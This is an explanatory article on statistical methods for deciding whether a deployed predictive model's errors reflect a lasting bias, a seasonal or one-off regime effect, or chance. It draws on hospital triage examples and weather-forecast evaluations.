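# Telling persistent model bias from regime-dependent noise in small deployment samples

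## What separates a lasting bias from a passing deviation?

A predictive model turns facts about a case, such as a patient's temperature and pulse, into a forecast, such as the chance that the patient will need intensive care. Before a model goes into use, its developers compare its forecasts with known outcomes to estimate how large its errors will be. After deployment, the errors sometimes exceed that estimate for weeks or months. Such a gap between observed and expected behaviour is a deviation, whatever its cause. Some deviations come from a flaw that will last as long as the model stays in use. Others fade when the season or the mix of cases changes, and some are due to chance. Repairing the model helps if the flaw is real but can make matters worse if it is not, and the people deciding whether to repair it usually have little data.

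A hypothetical hospital installs a triage model in December. The model estimates each emergency patient's risk of needing intensive care within a day. In earlier trials, the predicted and actual numbers of intensive-care cases agreed. From December to February, the staff record 200 patients. The predicted risks average 12%, which implies 24 intensive-care cases, but 16 occur, or 8%. The average prediction is four percentage points too high for this period.

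Four explanations fit this record. The model may have a persistent bias, overstating risk all year round, perhaps because its developers trained it on sicker patients than this hospital sees. It may have a conditional bias, an error that returns whenever a particular kind of period returns. For example, it may overstate risk every winter, and only then, because influenza causes fevers and fast pulses that produce high scores but seldom lead to intensive care. The error may also be a one-off regime effect, caused by something particular to this winter, such as an unusually mild strain of influenza. A regime is a stretch of time or set of conditions whose cases share influences, and a winter is one example. Finally, the model may be sound, and few of these 200 patients happened to deteriorate.

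The readings lead to different expectations about data that the hospital does not yet have:

| Reading | More patients from the same winter | Next summer | Next winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent bias | over-warning stays | over-warning stays | over-warning stays |
| Conditional bias | over-warning stays | gone | back again |
| One-off regime effect | over-warning stays | gone | gone |
| Chance | gone | gone | gone |

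### The parts of an error

A short equation makes the readings precise. Let $r$ number the regimes and $i$ the cases within a regime. Then

$$\text{error}_{ri} = b + u_r + e_{ri}$$

The first term, $b$, is the persistent bias, the part of the error that stays when the regime changes. The second, $u_r$, is the regime effect, which every case in regime $r$ shares. Its standard deviation across regimes, τ (tau), measures how much one winter typically differs from the next. The last, $e_{ri}$, is case noise, the variation between patients within one winter, with standard deviation σ (sigma). A conditional bias is a part of $u_r$ that takes the same value whenever the same kind of regime recurs.

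Case noise is large in the triage example. If the error is the predicted risk minus the outcome, a patient with a predicted risk of 12% who recovers on an ordinary ward has an error of +12 points, and one who needs intensive care has an error of −88. If 200 patients all have that predicted risk, and 184 recover on the ward while 16 need intensive care, the average error is the +4 in the hospital's record.

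Weather forecasters use almost the same split. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the error of the weather model Aurora into a persistent local part, a part that depends on the state of the atmosphere, and a remainder that the available information cannot capture. They describe this split as operational rather than causal. The same caution applies to $b$, $u_r$ and $e_{ri}$, which sort errors by how they behave and do not identify what caused them.

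### Why one regime cannot settle the matter

Averaging the errors of $m$ patients from a single winter gives $b + u_1$ plus the average case noise. The noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so with enough patients the average is close to $b + u_1$. A total of 4 points could mean $b = 4$ and $u_1 = 0$, or $b = 0$ and $u_1 = 4$, or $b = 7$ and $u_1 = -3$, where the winter's effect offsets part of a larger bias. Adding any number to $b$ and subtracting it from $u_1$ leaves every recorded error unchanged, so no method can separate the two using that winter's errors alone, however many patients there are.

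Medical statisticians face this problem in cluster trials, which assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment instead of single patients. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues (2012), in *Consort 2010 statement*, advise against trials with one cluster per treatment, because the treatment's effect is then "completely confounded with the cluster effect". They cite a recommended minimum of four clusters per treatment.

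Higgins, Higgins and Lin (2019), in *From one environment to many*, calculated how this affects a result that looks solid. They considered an experiment comparing two treatments, with 300 units on each, a strict significance threshold of 0.005 and a modest true difference. In its own environment, the experiment detects the difference with probability 0.93. In a new environment, with environmental effects on each treatment half as variable as the noise between cases, the chance of a significant result in the right direction falls to 0.57, and the chance of one in the wrong direction is 0.21. Enlarging the experiment without limit raises the first figure only to 0.69 and also raises the second, to 0.31. More cases make the result more precise for the environment tested, but they don't ensure that it holds in others.

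The hospital would need to know τ to argue that winters seldom differ by four points and that most of the sum must therefore be $b$. It cannot estimate τ from one winter, because τ describes differences between regimes. Chang, Huang and Ing (2021), in *Inference of Random Effects for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, proved more generally that when the number of clusters is fixed, the estimate of the variance between them does not converge on the true value, however many cases each cluster holds. The opposite design, with many regimes but only one case from each, is also limited because regime effect and case noise cannot be separated, as *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) points out. One patient from each of many winters would eventually reveal $b$, but not how much of the scatter came from winters and how much from patients.

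Telling a lasting bias from a passing deviation requires information from outside the winter's error record: other winters, other seasons, a second model run on the same patients, or a fault that an engineer finds in the software.

### Persistent over which span and which conditions?

The symbol $b$ is an average over regimes, so its value depends on the mix of regimes as well as on the model. Suppose a model over-warns by 4 points every winter, under-warns by 4 every summer and is accurate in spring and autumn. At a hospital with equal numbers of patients in each season, $b$ is zero. At a ski-resort hospital that sees 70% of its patients in winter and 10% in each other season, the same model has a $b$ of 2.4 points. No one can say whether the model has a persistent bias without first specifying the mix of future conditions.

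A claim of lasting bias also needs a time span. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after cardiac surgery. In Britain and Ireland, it overstated mortality by 1.5 percentage points in 2001 and 4.8 in 2011, so the bias kept the same direction but grew. The paper calls a test of a model in one place and one period "only a snapshot". *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) asks researchers to state the population, setting and period to which a performance figure refers. In its example, a model is built on records from 1990 to 2000. Each further year of use widens the gap between training and application, so the quantity that a hospital wants to know changes over time. If the hospital instead retrains every year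 on the latest ten years of records, the gap stays constant, but the claim is then about a retraining procedure rather than one fixed model. Xiong and colleagues include a time span in their estimate of Aurora's persistent error by giving less weight to older errors, at a rate that the user sets as a half-life.

Averaging across different conditions is most likely to hide conditional biases. At the hospital with equal seasons, the model's errors cancel over the year, so the yearly average shows no bias. Yet each winter, when intensive-care beds are scarcest, the model overestimates the need for them by four per hundred patients. Each summer, four more patients per hundred become critically ill than it predicts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing jointly for changes in case features and prediction correctness,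 because a joint test can detect a failure in one group of patients even when the overall score is steady.

Establishing a conditional bias requires data from more than one season and more than one year. Data from several winters and no summers would show that the over-warning recurs, but not that it depends on winter. With only one winter and one summer, we would know that the over-warning stopped but not whether it will return.

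### A changed model, changed inputs or changed records

How long a deviation lasts is a separate question from where it arises. The supplier may have changed the model, for instance by installing a new version in November. If the model is unchanged, its inputs may have shifted in one of two ways that look identical on a dashboard.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Alternatively, a database fault may have failed to match some subscribers with their activity and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case their listening and loyalty have not changed. Retraining or recalibrating the model may suit a changed population, while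 a database fault needs to be repaired at its source.

The same study simulated both causes, a change in behaviour and a database failure, and tested two standard ways of estimating a model's current accuracy before the true outcomes are known. One method assumes that the population has changed and reweights old cases to resemble the new ones. Its estimate of the F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01 after the change in behaviour and by 0.16 after the database failure. The other method assumes that only the recording has changed. Its estimate was off by 0.05 after the database failure and by 0.41 after the change in behaviour. Assuming that accuracy had stayed the same gave errors of 0.09 to 0.12 in these two scenarios, which were smaller than the error of either method when it assumed the wrong cause.

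Recorded outcomes can also mislead. Suppose the intensive-care unit is full in January and doctors treat some critically ill patients on ordinary wards. The records then show fewer intensive-care cases, and the model seems to give too many warnings even though the patients were as ill as it predicted. Leest and colleagues treat the recording of outcomes as a separate mechanism, which distorts measured performance without changing actual performance. Van Calster and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which staff who act on a warning may prevent the event the model predicted, so a useful model can look biased. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on focus groups with 37 practitioners, reports that some companies guard against this by withholding action on a small share of cases. Other teams said that regulation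 or business risk ruled this out.

None of these sources indicates how long a deviation will last. A database fault may last an afternoon or ten years, and an intensive-care unit may fill up one January by chance or every year.

### The vocabulary of statistical tests

The baseline is the number of cases expected if nothing is wrong, which here is 24 intensive-care cases among 200 patients. Suppose the hospital had decided in advance to raise an alert at 16 cases or fewer. If the model is accurate, every patient's risk is 12%, and the patients are independent of one another, this rule gives a false alarm (an alert when the fault is absent) in about 5% of winters. The rule's power is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. If the true rate is 8%, it detects the over-warning in about 57% of winters.

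The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing were wrong. For 16 cases, it is about 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses, if its assumptions hold. The interval for the true intensive-care rate is about 5% to 13%, so the data are compatible both with over-warning by 7 points and with no over-warning.

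*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these quantities are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. A common error is to read a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% probability that chance produced the result. The p-value is calculated by assuming that only chance is at work, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true.

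Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, so a small one does not show which assumption failed. The calculation for the hospital assumed that the true rate is the same every winter. If the rate instead varies between winters with a standard deviation of 2 points, there will be 16 cases or fewer in roughly one winter in ten, even if the model is accurate. A small p-value is therefore evidence against chance, but it does not show whether the cause is a persistent bias, a conditional bias or a one-off regime effect.

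The other doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Errors close together in time are often similar, a pattern called autocorrelation. If an influenza outbreak causes false warnings on Monday, it will probably cause more on Tuesday. Kim, Schauer and Ciolino (2025) explain in *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* that members of any natural group, such as students in one classroom or patients of one hospital, share influences in this way. Two hundred patients from one hospital therefore provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent patients.

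### Two opposite mistakes

The hospital can go wrong by treating a passing effect as a flaw in the model. Suppose a mild influenza strain lowered the winter rate, and the hospital responded by cutting every predicted risk by a third. When the true rate returns to 12% in spring, the model predicts 8%, so the correction has created a bias. One practitioner in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues described this happening through automatic retraining, when a model adapts to a transient event and its performance drops after the event ends.

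The opposite mistake is to treat a flaw as noise. If the hospital waits, the over-warning continues and the staff learn to ignore the alerts. A practitioner in the same study recalled a data filter that wrongly excluded a quarter of the data, which the team noticed only after a few months. Real faults are easy to miss because metrics "naturally go up or down", as another practitioner put it.

Manufacturers faced the same two errors in quality control a century ago. In work dating from 1924, Walter Shewhart distinguished common-cause variation from special-cause variation. *Understanding and managing variation* (Bowen and Neuhauser, 2013) defines common-cause variation as the random variation of a stable process, while special-cause variation comes from outside the process. W. Edwards Deming later warned against blaming a special cause for ordinary variation, which leads to what Lean Blog's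 *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) calls tampering. Guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely, as *impact of process tampering on variation* notes. In the triage rule, raising the alert threshold from 16 cases to 19 cuts the chance of missing a true rate of 8% from about 43% to 18%, but increases the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 16%.

Shewhart's remedy was the control chart, which plots a measurement over time between limits that mark its normal range. The chart can show whether a deviation exceeds ordinary variation, but not whether it will last, because a freak winter and a broken model can both push the measurement past the limits. If the hospital sets the limits from the model's first months of use, a bias present since installation becomes part of the normal range, and the chart will never flag it.

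## How much evidence does a small sample contain?

Shared influences reduce the information in a sample by an amount that depends on how much winters differ and how many the hospital has observed. Suppose the hospital also uses a model to predict how many days each patient will stay. Staff check its forecasts for 50 patients in each of four winters and find them 0.8 days too long on average. The errors have a standard deviation σ of 3 days within a winter, and the shared effect has a standard deviation τ of 1 day between winters. An analyst who treated all 200 patients as independent observations would call the bias established, but one who treated only the four winters as independent would not.

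### The floor under the standard error

With $R$ regimes and $m$ cases in each, the average error is

$$\bar{y} = b + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} u_r + \frac{1}{Rm}\sum_{r,i} e_{ri}$$

The bias $b$ is a constant and adds no variance. If the regime effects are independent of one another and of the case noise, the variances of the other two terms add up. An average of $R$ independent effects, each with variance τ², has variance τ²/R, and an average of $Rm$ independent noise terms has variance σ²/(Rm). Therefore

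$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Rm}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed average and $b$. Checking more patients each winter increases $m$, which shrinks only the second term, so the standard error cannot fall below $\tau/\sqrt{R}$, which is half a day for four winters.

In the example, the variance is 1/4 + 9/200 = 0.295 and the standard error is 0.54 days, so the observed 0.8 lies 1.5 standard errors from zero. An analyst who ignored the winters would divide the total variance of a single error, 1 + 9 = 10, by 200 and get a standard error of 0.22 days and a ratio of 3.6. If the model were unbiased and the patients independent, a ratio that large would occur about three times in 10,000.

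The hospital must also compare the ratio of 1.5 with a larger critical value than the familiar 1.96, because it has only four winter averages from which to estimate the scatter between winters. It should use a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of winters, which has a critical value of 3.18 at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.24, and the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from −0.9 to 2.5 days.

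The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same standard error. Here it is 10/0.295, or about 34. The table keeps τ and σ fixed and changes only how the hospital collects its cases.

| Winters | Patients per winter | Total patients | Standard error (days) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.54 | 34 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 39 |
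| 8 | 25 | 200 | 0.41 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.31 | 105 |

Checking 1,800 more patients from the same winters adds the equivalent of five independent cases, whereas spreading the original 200 patients over twenty winters adds the equivalent of about 70.

These figures apply to lasting bias. If the hospital only wants to know how far off the model was in those four winters, the winters' effects are part of the error it is measuring, so all 200 patients count as separate observations and the standard error is 0.21 days.

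### The design effect

Survey statisticians express the same result through the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, which is the share of the total variance that lies between regimes. Compared with independent cases, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For the length-of-stay model, ρ is 0.1 and the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 200 patients are again equivalent to about 34 independent ones. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the equivalent formula for regression and warn that the errors from ignoring it "can be enormous when clusters are large", even if the correlation within each cluster is very small.

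For the triage model, if the true rate of intensive care varies between winters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around a mean of 12%, ρ is only about 0.004, because yes-or-no outcomes vary so much between patients that differences between winters account for little of the total variance. Yet 200 patients from one winter have a design effect of 1.75, so they provide about as much information as 114 independent patients. Even 20,000 patients from a large hospital in that winter would have an effective sample size of only about 260.

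The formula holds if every regime has the same number of cases, every pair of cases within a regime is equally correlated, and cases from different regimes are uncorrelated. Four winters are also too few regimes to estimate ρ well. If winter averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed one. If the hospital calculated an effective sample size of 34 from its own four winters, that figure would therefore be very rough.

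### Errors that run on from day to day

Autocorrelation calls for a different formula. Let $\rho_1$ be the correlation between successive errors, and suppose that it fades geometrically, to $\rho_1^2$ two steps apart, $\rho_1^3$ three steps apart and so on. In a long series, adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of the average by

$$1 + 2(\rho_1 + \rho_1^2 + \dots) = \frac{1+\rho_1}{1-\rho_1}$$

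so the effective sample size is $n(1-\rho_1)/(1+\rho_1)$. With a correlation of 0.6, 200 daily errors are worth 50 independent ones. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026) arrives at the same factor for successive radio measurements along a traverse of the Moon.

This formula applies only when the correlation fades geometrically. In the length-of-stay example, the correlation doesn't fade within a winter. Any two patients from the same winter have errors correlated at 0.1, whether they arrive one day apart or two months apart. An analyst who measured only the correlation between neighbours and applied the formula would get an effective sample size of 164, when the correct figure is 34.

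*Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) tested such corrections on real weather forecasts. It ran the system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) twice a day over two and a half years of past weather. A second run differed only in the number of parallel processes, which changed the rounding of some sums but none of the science, so any difference in average skill between the two runs was chance. The errors of five-day forecasts made 12 hours apart had a correlation of 0.76. For paired differences, meaning one run's error minus the other's on the same forecast, the correlation was 0.15.

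Because of the remaining correlation, an uncorrected test over four-month periods still found a "significant" difference between the two identical systems at one or more forecast ranges in five of eight cases. Geer calculated that the error bars should be 22% wider, which is equivalent to losing a third of the forecasts. A correction based only on neighbouring forecasts widened them by just 13%, because it missed the correlation between forecasts a day apart.

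A short series also gives an unreliable estimate of the correction. In Geer's simulations, the correct factor for the error bars was about 1.22, but samples of 10 forecasts gave an average estimate of 0.87, which would make the error bars narrower than for independent data. Samples of 60 forecasts gave an average estimate of 1.16, but individual estimates ranged from 0.65 to 1.98. Geer therefore recommends using a fixed factor from a large archive instead of estimating it from the sample under test.

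Other fields also struggle to estimate autocorrelation from short series. *Everything you wish to know about correlations but are afraid to ask* (2020) warns that the estimated correlations are badly distorted when the series is no longer than the time over which its values stay correlated. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), which simulates the atmospheres of giant stars, treats the estimate as unreliable unless the series is at least 50 times as long as the autocorrelation time, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. For daily errors with a factor of seven, that rule would require 350 days of data. *Effective Sample Size for Statistical Significance* partially addresses the problem for short climate records by fitting a geometric curve to the estimated correlations and giving the uncertain long-range ones less weight. This makes the estimate more stable, but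 only if the correlation does fade geometrically.

Serial dependence affects accurate models too, because if events persist from day to day, accurate forecasts of them must also persist. In *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, Wilks (2010) studied the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Serial dependence added more variance to the score as forecasts became more accurate and as events became rarer.

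Checking whether a correction is needed requires the forecast scores, not just the outcomes. In *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, Jarman and Smith (2018) built one artificial system whose outcomes were correlated in time while its forecast scores were not, and another where the reverse was true. They suggest averaging the scores in consecutive blocks, then shuffling the scores and averaging them in blocks again. In one example with 128 scores in blocks of 16, the averages had a variance of 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling, so each block was equivalent to about five independent scores. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from only eight blocks, and Jarman and Smith acknowledge that very small samples are a challenge for any resampling method.

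### Testing with a handful of regimes

The simplest defence is to average the errors within each regime and run an ordinary t-test on those averages. This doesn't require an estimate of ρ, because the scatter between the averages already includes both regime effects and case noise. With four winters, the test has four data points, regardless of the number of patients.

With so few points, the test's false-alarm rate is exact only if the winter averages are independent and come from normal distributions with equal variances. Having many patients in each winter doesn't relax this requirement. As MacKinnon and colleagues explain, the theory that justifies the test for a few large clusters assumes that dependence within a cluster fades as the cluster grows. An effect shared by every case in a winter doesn't fade, so even an average over 10,000 patients reflects the distribution of the winters'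 effects, however far from normal it is. Four winters are too few to check that distribution.

MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum number of clusters, including the 50 that practitioners sometimes quote. The usual cluster-adjusted test is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable conditions but fails with 200 in bad ones, which include unequal cluster sizes. In one simulation they cite, half of all cases came from a single cluster, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms almost half the time, even with 201 clusters. A hospital that pools patients from one huge epidemic winter and several quiet ones is in a similar position.

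After a model update, a hospital may want to compare the new version's first winter with several winters under the old one. Four earlier winters give a usable measure of ordinary scatter, but the new version has only one data point. For a t-test to find the difference significant at the 5% level, the new winter would have to differ from the earlier average by about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the earlier winters. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) proves that, with many comparison clusters, the false-alarm rate depends only on how variable the single cluster is relative to the others. The hospital can't estimate that variability from one winter, and if the new conditions were twice as variable as the old, a nominal rate of 5% would become about 33%.

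The analyst also has to decide where one regime ends and the next begins. Cutting each winter into twelve weeks turns four data points into 48 and makes the standard error look much smaller, but the weeks still share the winter's effect. Economists check such choices with placebo tests, in which they assign an invented policy to randomly chosen American states and count how often they detect an effect on earnings. MacKinnon and colleagues report that treating people as independent, or grouping them more finely than by state, produced false positives far more often than the nominal rate. A hospital with a long archive could do the same by testing for imaginary model updates on dates when nothing changed.

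### How many regimes are enough?

Suppose the bias is as large as τ, and each regime has enough cases to make case noise negligible. A two-sided t-test at the 5% level then needs ten regimes to detect the bias with 80% power. It needs 34 regimes if the bias is half as large, and five if it is twice as large. For the length-of-stay model, detecting a one-day bias takes twelve winters, because averages of 50 patients still contain some case noise. With four winters, the test would detect that bias only about a quarter of the time, so the hospital's non-significant result is weak evidence that the model is sound.

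Ten independent data points can be collected in a few months if regimes are short, such as weather patterns that last a week and don't affect the next, but collecting ten winters takes ten years, and few deployed models stay unchanged for that long. O'Reilly, MacLeod and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades*, note that daily forecasting yields about 365 forecasts a year to check, while a forecast for the winter effectively yields one. They compared winter forecasts from 2004–2013 with those from 2014–2023 and saw some signs of improvement, but could not rule out that the second decade was easier to predict. The models had also changed over that time. Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, points out that a record spanning several revisions of a model describes their average performance and may not indicate how well the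 next forecast will do.

Forecasters partly get around this with hindcasts, in which a current model forecasts past seasons using only the information available before each one. A hospital can likewise run a new model on old records, if it has them. Hindcasts apply the same model to every season, but the sample is still limited to the winters on record.

Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, examined how far conclusions from 20 years of hindcasts can be trusted. They studied eight models' forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that shapes Europe's winters, for the winters from 1960 to 2001. One ECMWF model's forecasts had a correlation of −0.42 with the observed oscillation before 1980 and +0.45 from 1980 on. The correlation over the full period was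 −0.12, but someone with only the later winters would have concluded that the model had useful skill.

The study mainly tested an earlier claim, based on 20 years of hindcasts, that seasonal models were persistently underconfident, meaning that the simulated winters in each forecast scattered too widely given how well their average predicted reality. Shi and colleagues recalculated the ratio behind this claim, which exceeds 1 for an underconfident model, on thousands of random selections of years. Many selections of 20 years gave ratios well above 1, but with 40 years almost all ratios fell below 1, which indicates overconfidence. The 40-year ratios agree partly because any two selections of 40 years out of 42 share at least 38. The researchers also tried sampling years with replacement and extrapolating from shorter periods, and they report only minor differences.

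In *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026) used 132 simulations for each of 23 winters, over 3,000 in all. They again found the predictable signal too weak relative to the noise, but when they resampled the years, the comparison reversed in 21% of the resamples. The result was statistically significant only for winters with an active El Niño or La Niña, when forecasts are more skilful. The model's correlation with the real oscillation was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.74. They estimate that infinitely many simulations would raise the correlation only to 0.46 and leave the interval about as wide, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 23 winters.

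Even those winters may not be independent. ECMWF reports that the ratio for the oscillation varied considerably between decades of the twentieth century, so neighbouring years may share influences that last longer than a season. Overlapping averages also make a sample look larger than it is. Shi and colleagues criticise a related analysis of 46 forecasts, one started each year and each covering four years. They estimate that these are equivalent to about ten independent forecasts. A dashboard that plots a 90-day average every day has the same problem.

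Extreme seasons can also dominate a small sample. Mason describes 30 years of rainfall forecasts for Kalbarri in Western Australia that had a correlation of 0.39 with the observed rainfall. Without the three wettest years, the correlation was 0.08.

### Rare failures

Some faults are too rare to show up in an average. Suppose the triage model very rarely assigns almost no risk to a patient in septic shock. If this happens independently with probability $p$ per patient, the chance of seeing no such failure among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. After 1,000 patients without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a failure.

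A few failures pin the rate down only slightly better. If they strike independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% intervals are wide and lopsided:

| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |

Suppose the model fails once among 1,000 patients in autumn and five times among 1,000 in winter. This fivefold rise is only weak evidence that the failure rate changed. If the rate had stayed the same, each of the six failures would be equally likely to fall in either season, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time.

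Failures often arrive in bursts, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose the hospital expects one failure per season and sees four. If failures are independent, the chance of four or more is about 2%. But suppose every failure comes from a faulty data feed, and each faulty feed causes four failures before someone notices. An average of one failure per season then means one faulty feed every four seasons. The chance of at least one faulty feed in a given season, and therefore at least four failures, is 22%. The hospital should count separate causes where it can identify them, because four failures in one afternoon may have a single cause.

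The rule of three is also unreliable when failures come in bursts. A fault that appears only under certain conditions, such as an influenza wave, may be absent from thousands of consecutive patients. The relevant $n$ is then the number of seasons, which is too small for the $3/n$ shortcut, so the limit must be calculated with the exact formula. Four seasons without a failure are compatible with a fault that occurs in up to 53% of seasons.

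## Which comparisons cancel the effect of the regime?

Few hospitals can wait ten winters for an answer. A quicker approach is to compare two things that the winter affects equally. Hurricane forecasters do this when they rank models on the same storms, and vaccine-safety researchers do it when they compare the same people at different times. The hospital could run a second model, such as a simple scoring rule, on the same patients. Whatever made this winter's patients unusual would then affect both models' errors, and subtracting one error from the other would remove much of that effect.

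### Subtracting one model's error from another's

To see what disappears, split the regime effect into a part $s_r$ that both models share and a part $v_r$ that belongs to one model. For model A,

$$\text{error}^A_{ri} = b^A + s_r + v^A_r + e^A_{ri}$$

and likewise for model B. Their paired difference on the same patient is

$$d_{ri} = (b^A - b^B) + (v^A_r - v^B_r) + (e^A_{ri} - e^B_{ri})$$

The shared effect $s_r$ cancels. The first bracket is the relative bias, which the hospital wants to know. The second is the model-by-regime interaction, the extent to which this winter suits one model better than the other. Data from more patients in the same winter would not shrink this interaction, so the standard error still has a floor, though usually a lower one.

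How much pairing lowers the standard error depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If the models have the same variances, and their regime effects and case noise both have correlation $c$, the variance of the average paired difference is $2(1-c)$ times that of one model's average error. For the length-of-stay model, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the standard error from 0.54 to 0.24 days. A t-test on the four winters could then detect a difference of 0.8 days between the models, whereas a single model's bias would have to reach 1.7 days to be detected. If the correlation is below 0.5, the paired difference is noisier than one model's error.

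Subtracting one model's error from the other's on the same patients hides any flaw the models share. If both overstate risk by four points, the difference is zero. When the error is the prediction minus the outcome, the outcome cancels too, leaving only one prediction minus the other. The hospital could calculate that on the day of admission, but it would learn only that the models disagree, not which is wrong.

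Finding out which version is closer to the truth requires a score that uses the outcome, such as the squared error. The regime can then determine which version scores better. One example is the hospital that cut its predicted risks from 12% to 8% after a mild winter. While the true rate is 8%, the corrected version's average squared error is lower by 0.0016. When the rate returns to 12%, the original's is lower by the same amount. A paired comparison within the mild winter would favour the corrected version however many patients it included.

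### How many paired forecasts does a small change need?

Geer's experiments at ECMWF included two runs that differed only in rounding. Geer also tested a real change with a third run, which left out one of seven satellite instruments that measure temperature in layers of the atmosphere. Each run made 1,885 forecasts between January 2011 and July 2013. The score was the typical error, in metres, in the predicted height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up, whose height traces the large highs and lows of the northern hemisphere.

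Five-day errors reached 65 m in winter and sometimes fell to 20 m in summer. Removing the instrument increased the average error by 0.18 m. Comparing a winter with the instrument to a summer without it would have shown the error falling by hundreds of times that amount. Subtracting the runs with and without the instrument forecast by forecast removed the seasonal cycle and most of the correlation between successive scores.

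The paired differences still had a standard deviation of 1.76 m, because small disturbances grow chaotically and change which run is better from day to day. With 60 forecasts, the standard error is $1.76/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.23 m, so the effect of 0.18 m is only 0.8 standard errors from zero. With the 1,875 forecasts that Geer could check at five days, the standard error is 0.04 m, and the effect is 4.4 standard errors from zero. Widening the error bars by 22% to allow for the remaining correlation reduces these ratios to about 0.65 and 3.6.

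Geer confirmed this by splitting the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts. An uncorrected test detected the missing instrument in five blocks, but it also detected a difference between the two scientifically identical runs in three blocks. Geer calculated that a typical improvement of 0.5% becomes significant with 424 forecasts. With that many, the expected result is exactly at the significance threshold, so the test would miss the improvement about half the time. Detecting it with 80% power takes roughly twice as many forecasts.

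Spacing the forecasts further apart removes nearly all the correlation, but collecting enough of them takes longer. At two forecasts a day, the 424 needed would take 212 days. At one every two days, only 286 would be needed because they are nearly independent, but they would take 572 days.

### Measuring noise with an unchanged model

The run that changed only the rounding shows how large a difference chance can produce, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. For ten-day forecasts, removing the instrument increased the error by 0.38 m, but changing the rounding increased it by 0.35 m, so the first increase is no evidence that the instrument matters at that range. The runs that differed only in rounding also differed in the same direction over three or four consecutive forecast days, which an analyst could easily mistake for a real effect.

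With the wider error bars, Geer's test raised six false alarms in 124 comparisons between identical systems, about as many as a 5% rate implies. Without them, it raised 14.

Even with a correct test, the chance of at least one false alarm grows as analysts repeat it. Geer estimated that each experiment yields about four independent scores, from two hemispheres and two ranges of forecast. Three experiments therefore require twelve tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. To hold that chance at 5%, analysts must run each test at a significance level of $1 - 0.95^{1/12}$, or about 0.4%, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.9. A hospital that checks four measures on three wards has the same problem, though it is less severe if the measures are correlated.

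Language-model evaluators can measure noise in a similar way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning one model on the same questions measures only prediction noise. Reruns can show that a difference exceeds chance, but not that it would hold in another season, because two copies of one model cannot have a model-by-regime interaction.

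Pairing also cancels less when the models differ more. *GraphCast* (2022), the original evaluation of the AI weather model, used Geer's method to compare it with ECMWF's physics-based model. The paired differences were correlated in time, so strongly for some variables and forecast ranges that 730 forecasts carried only as much information as 16 independent ones, while for others the equivalent number was as high as 501.

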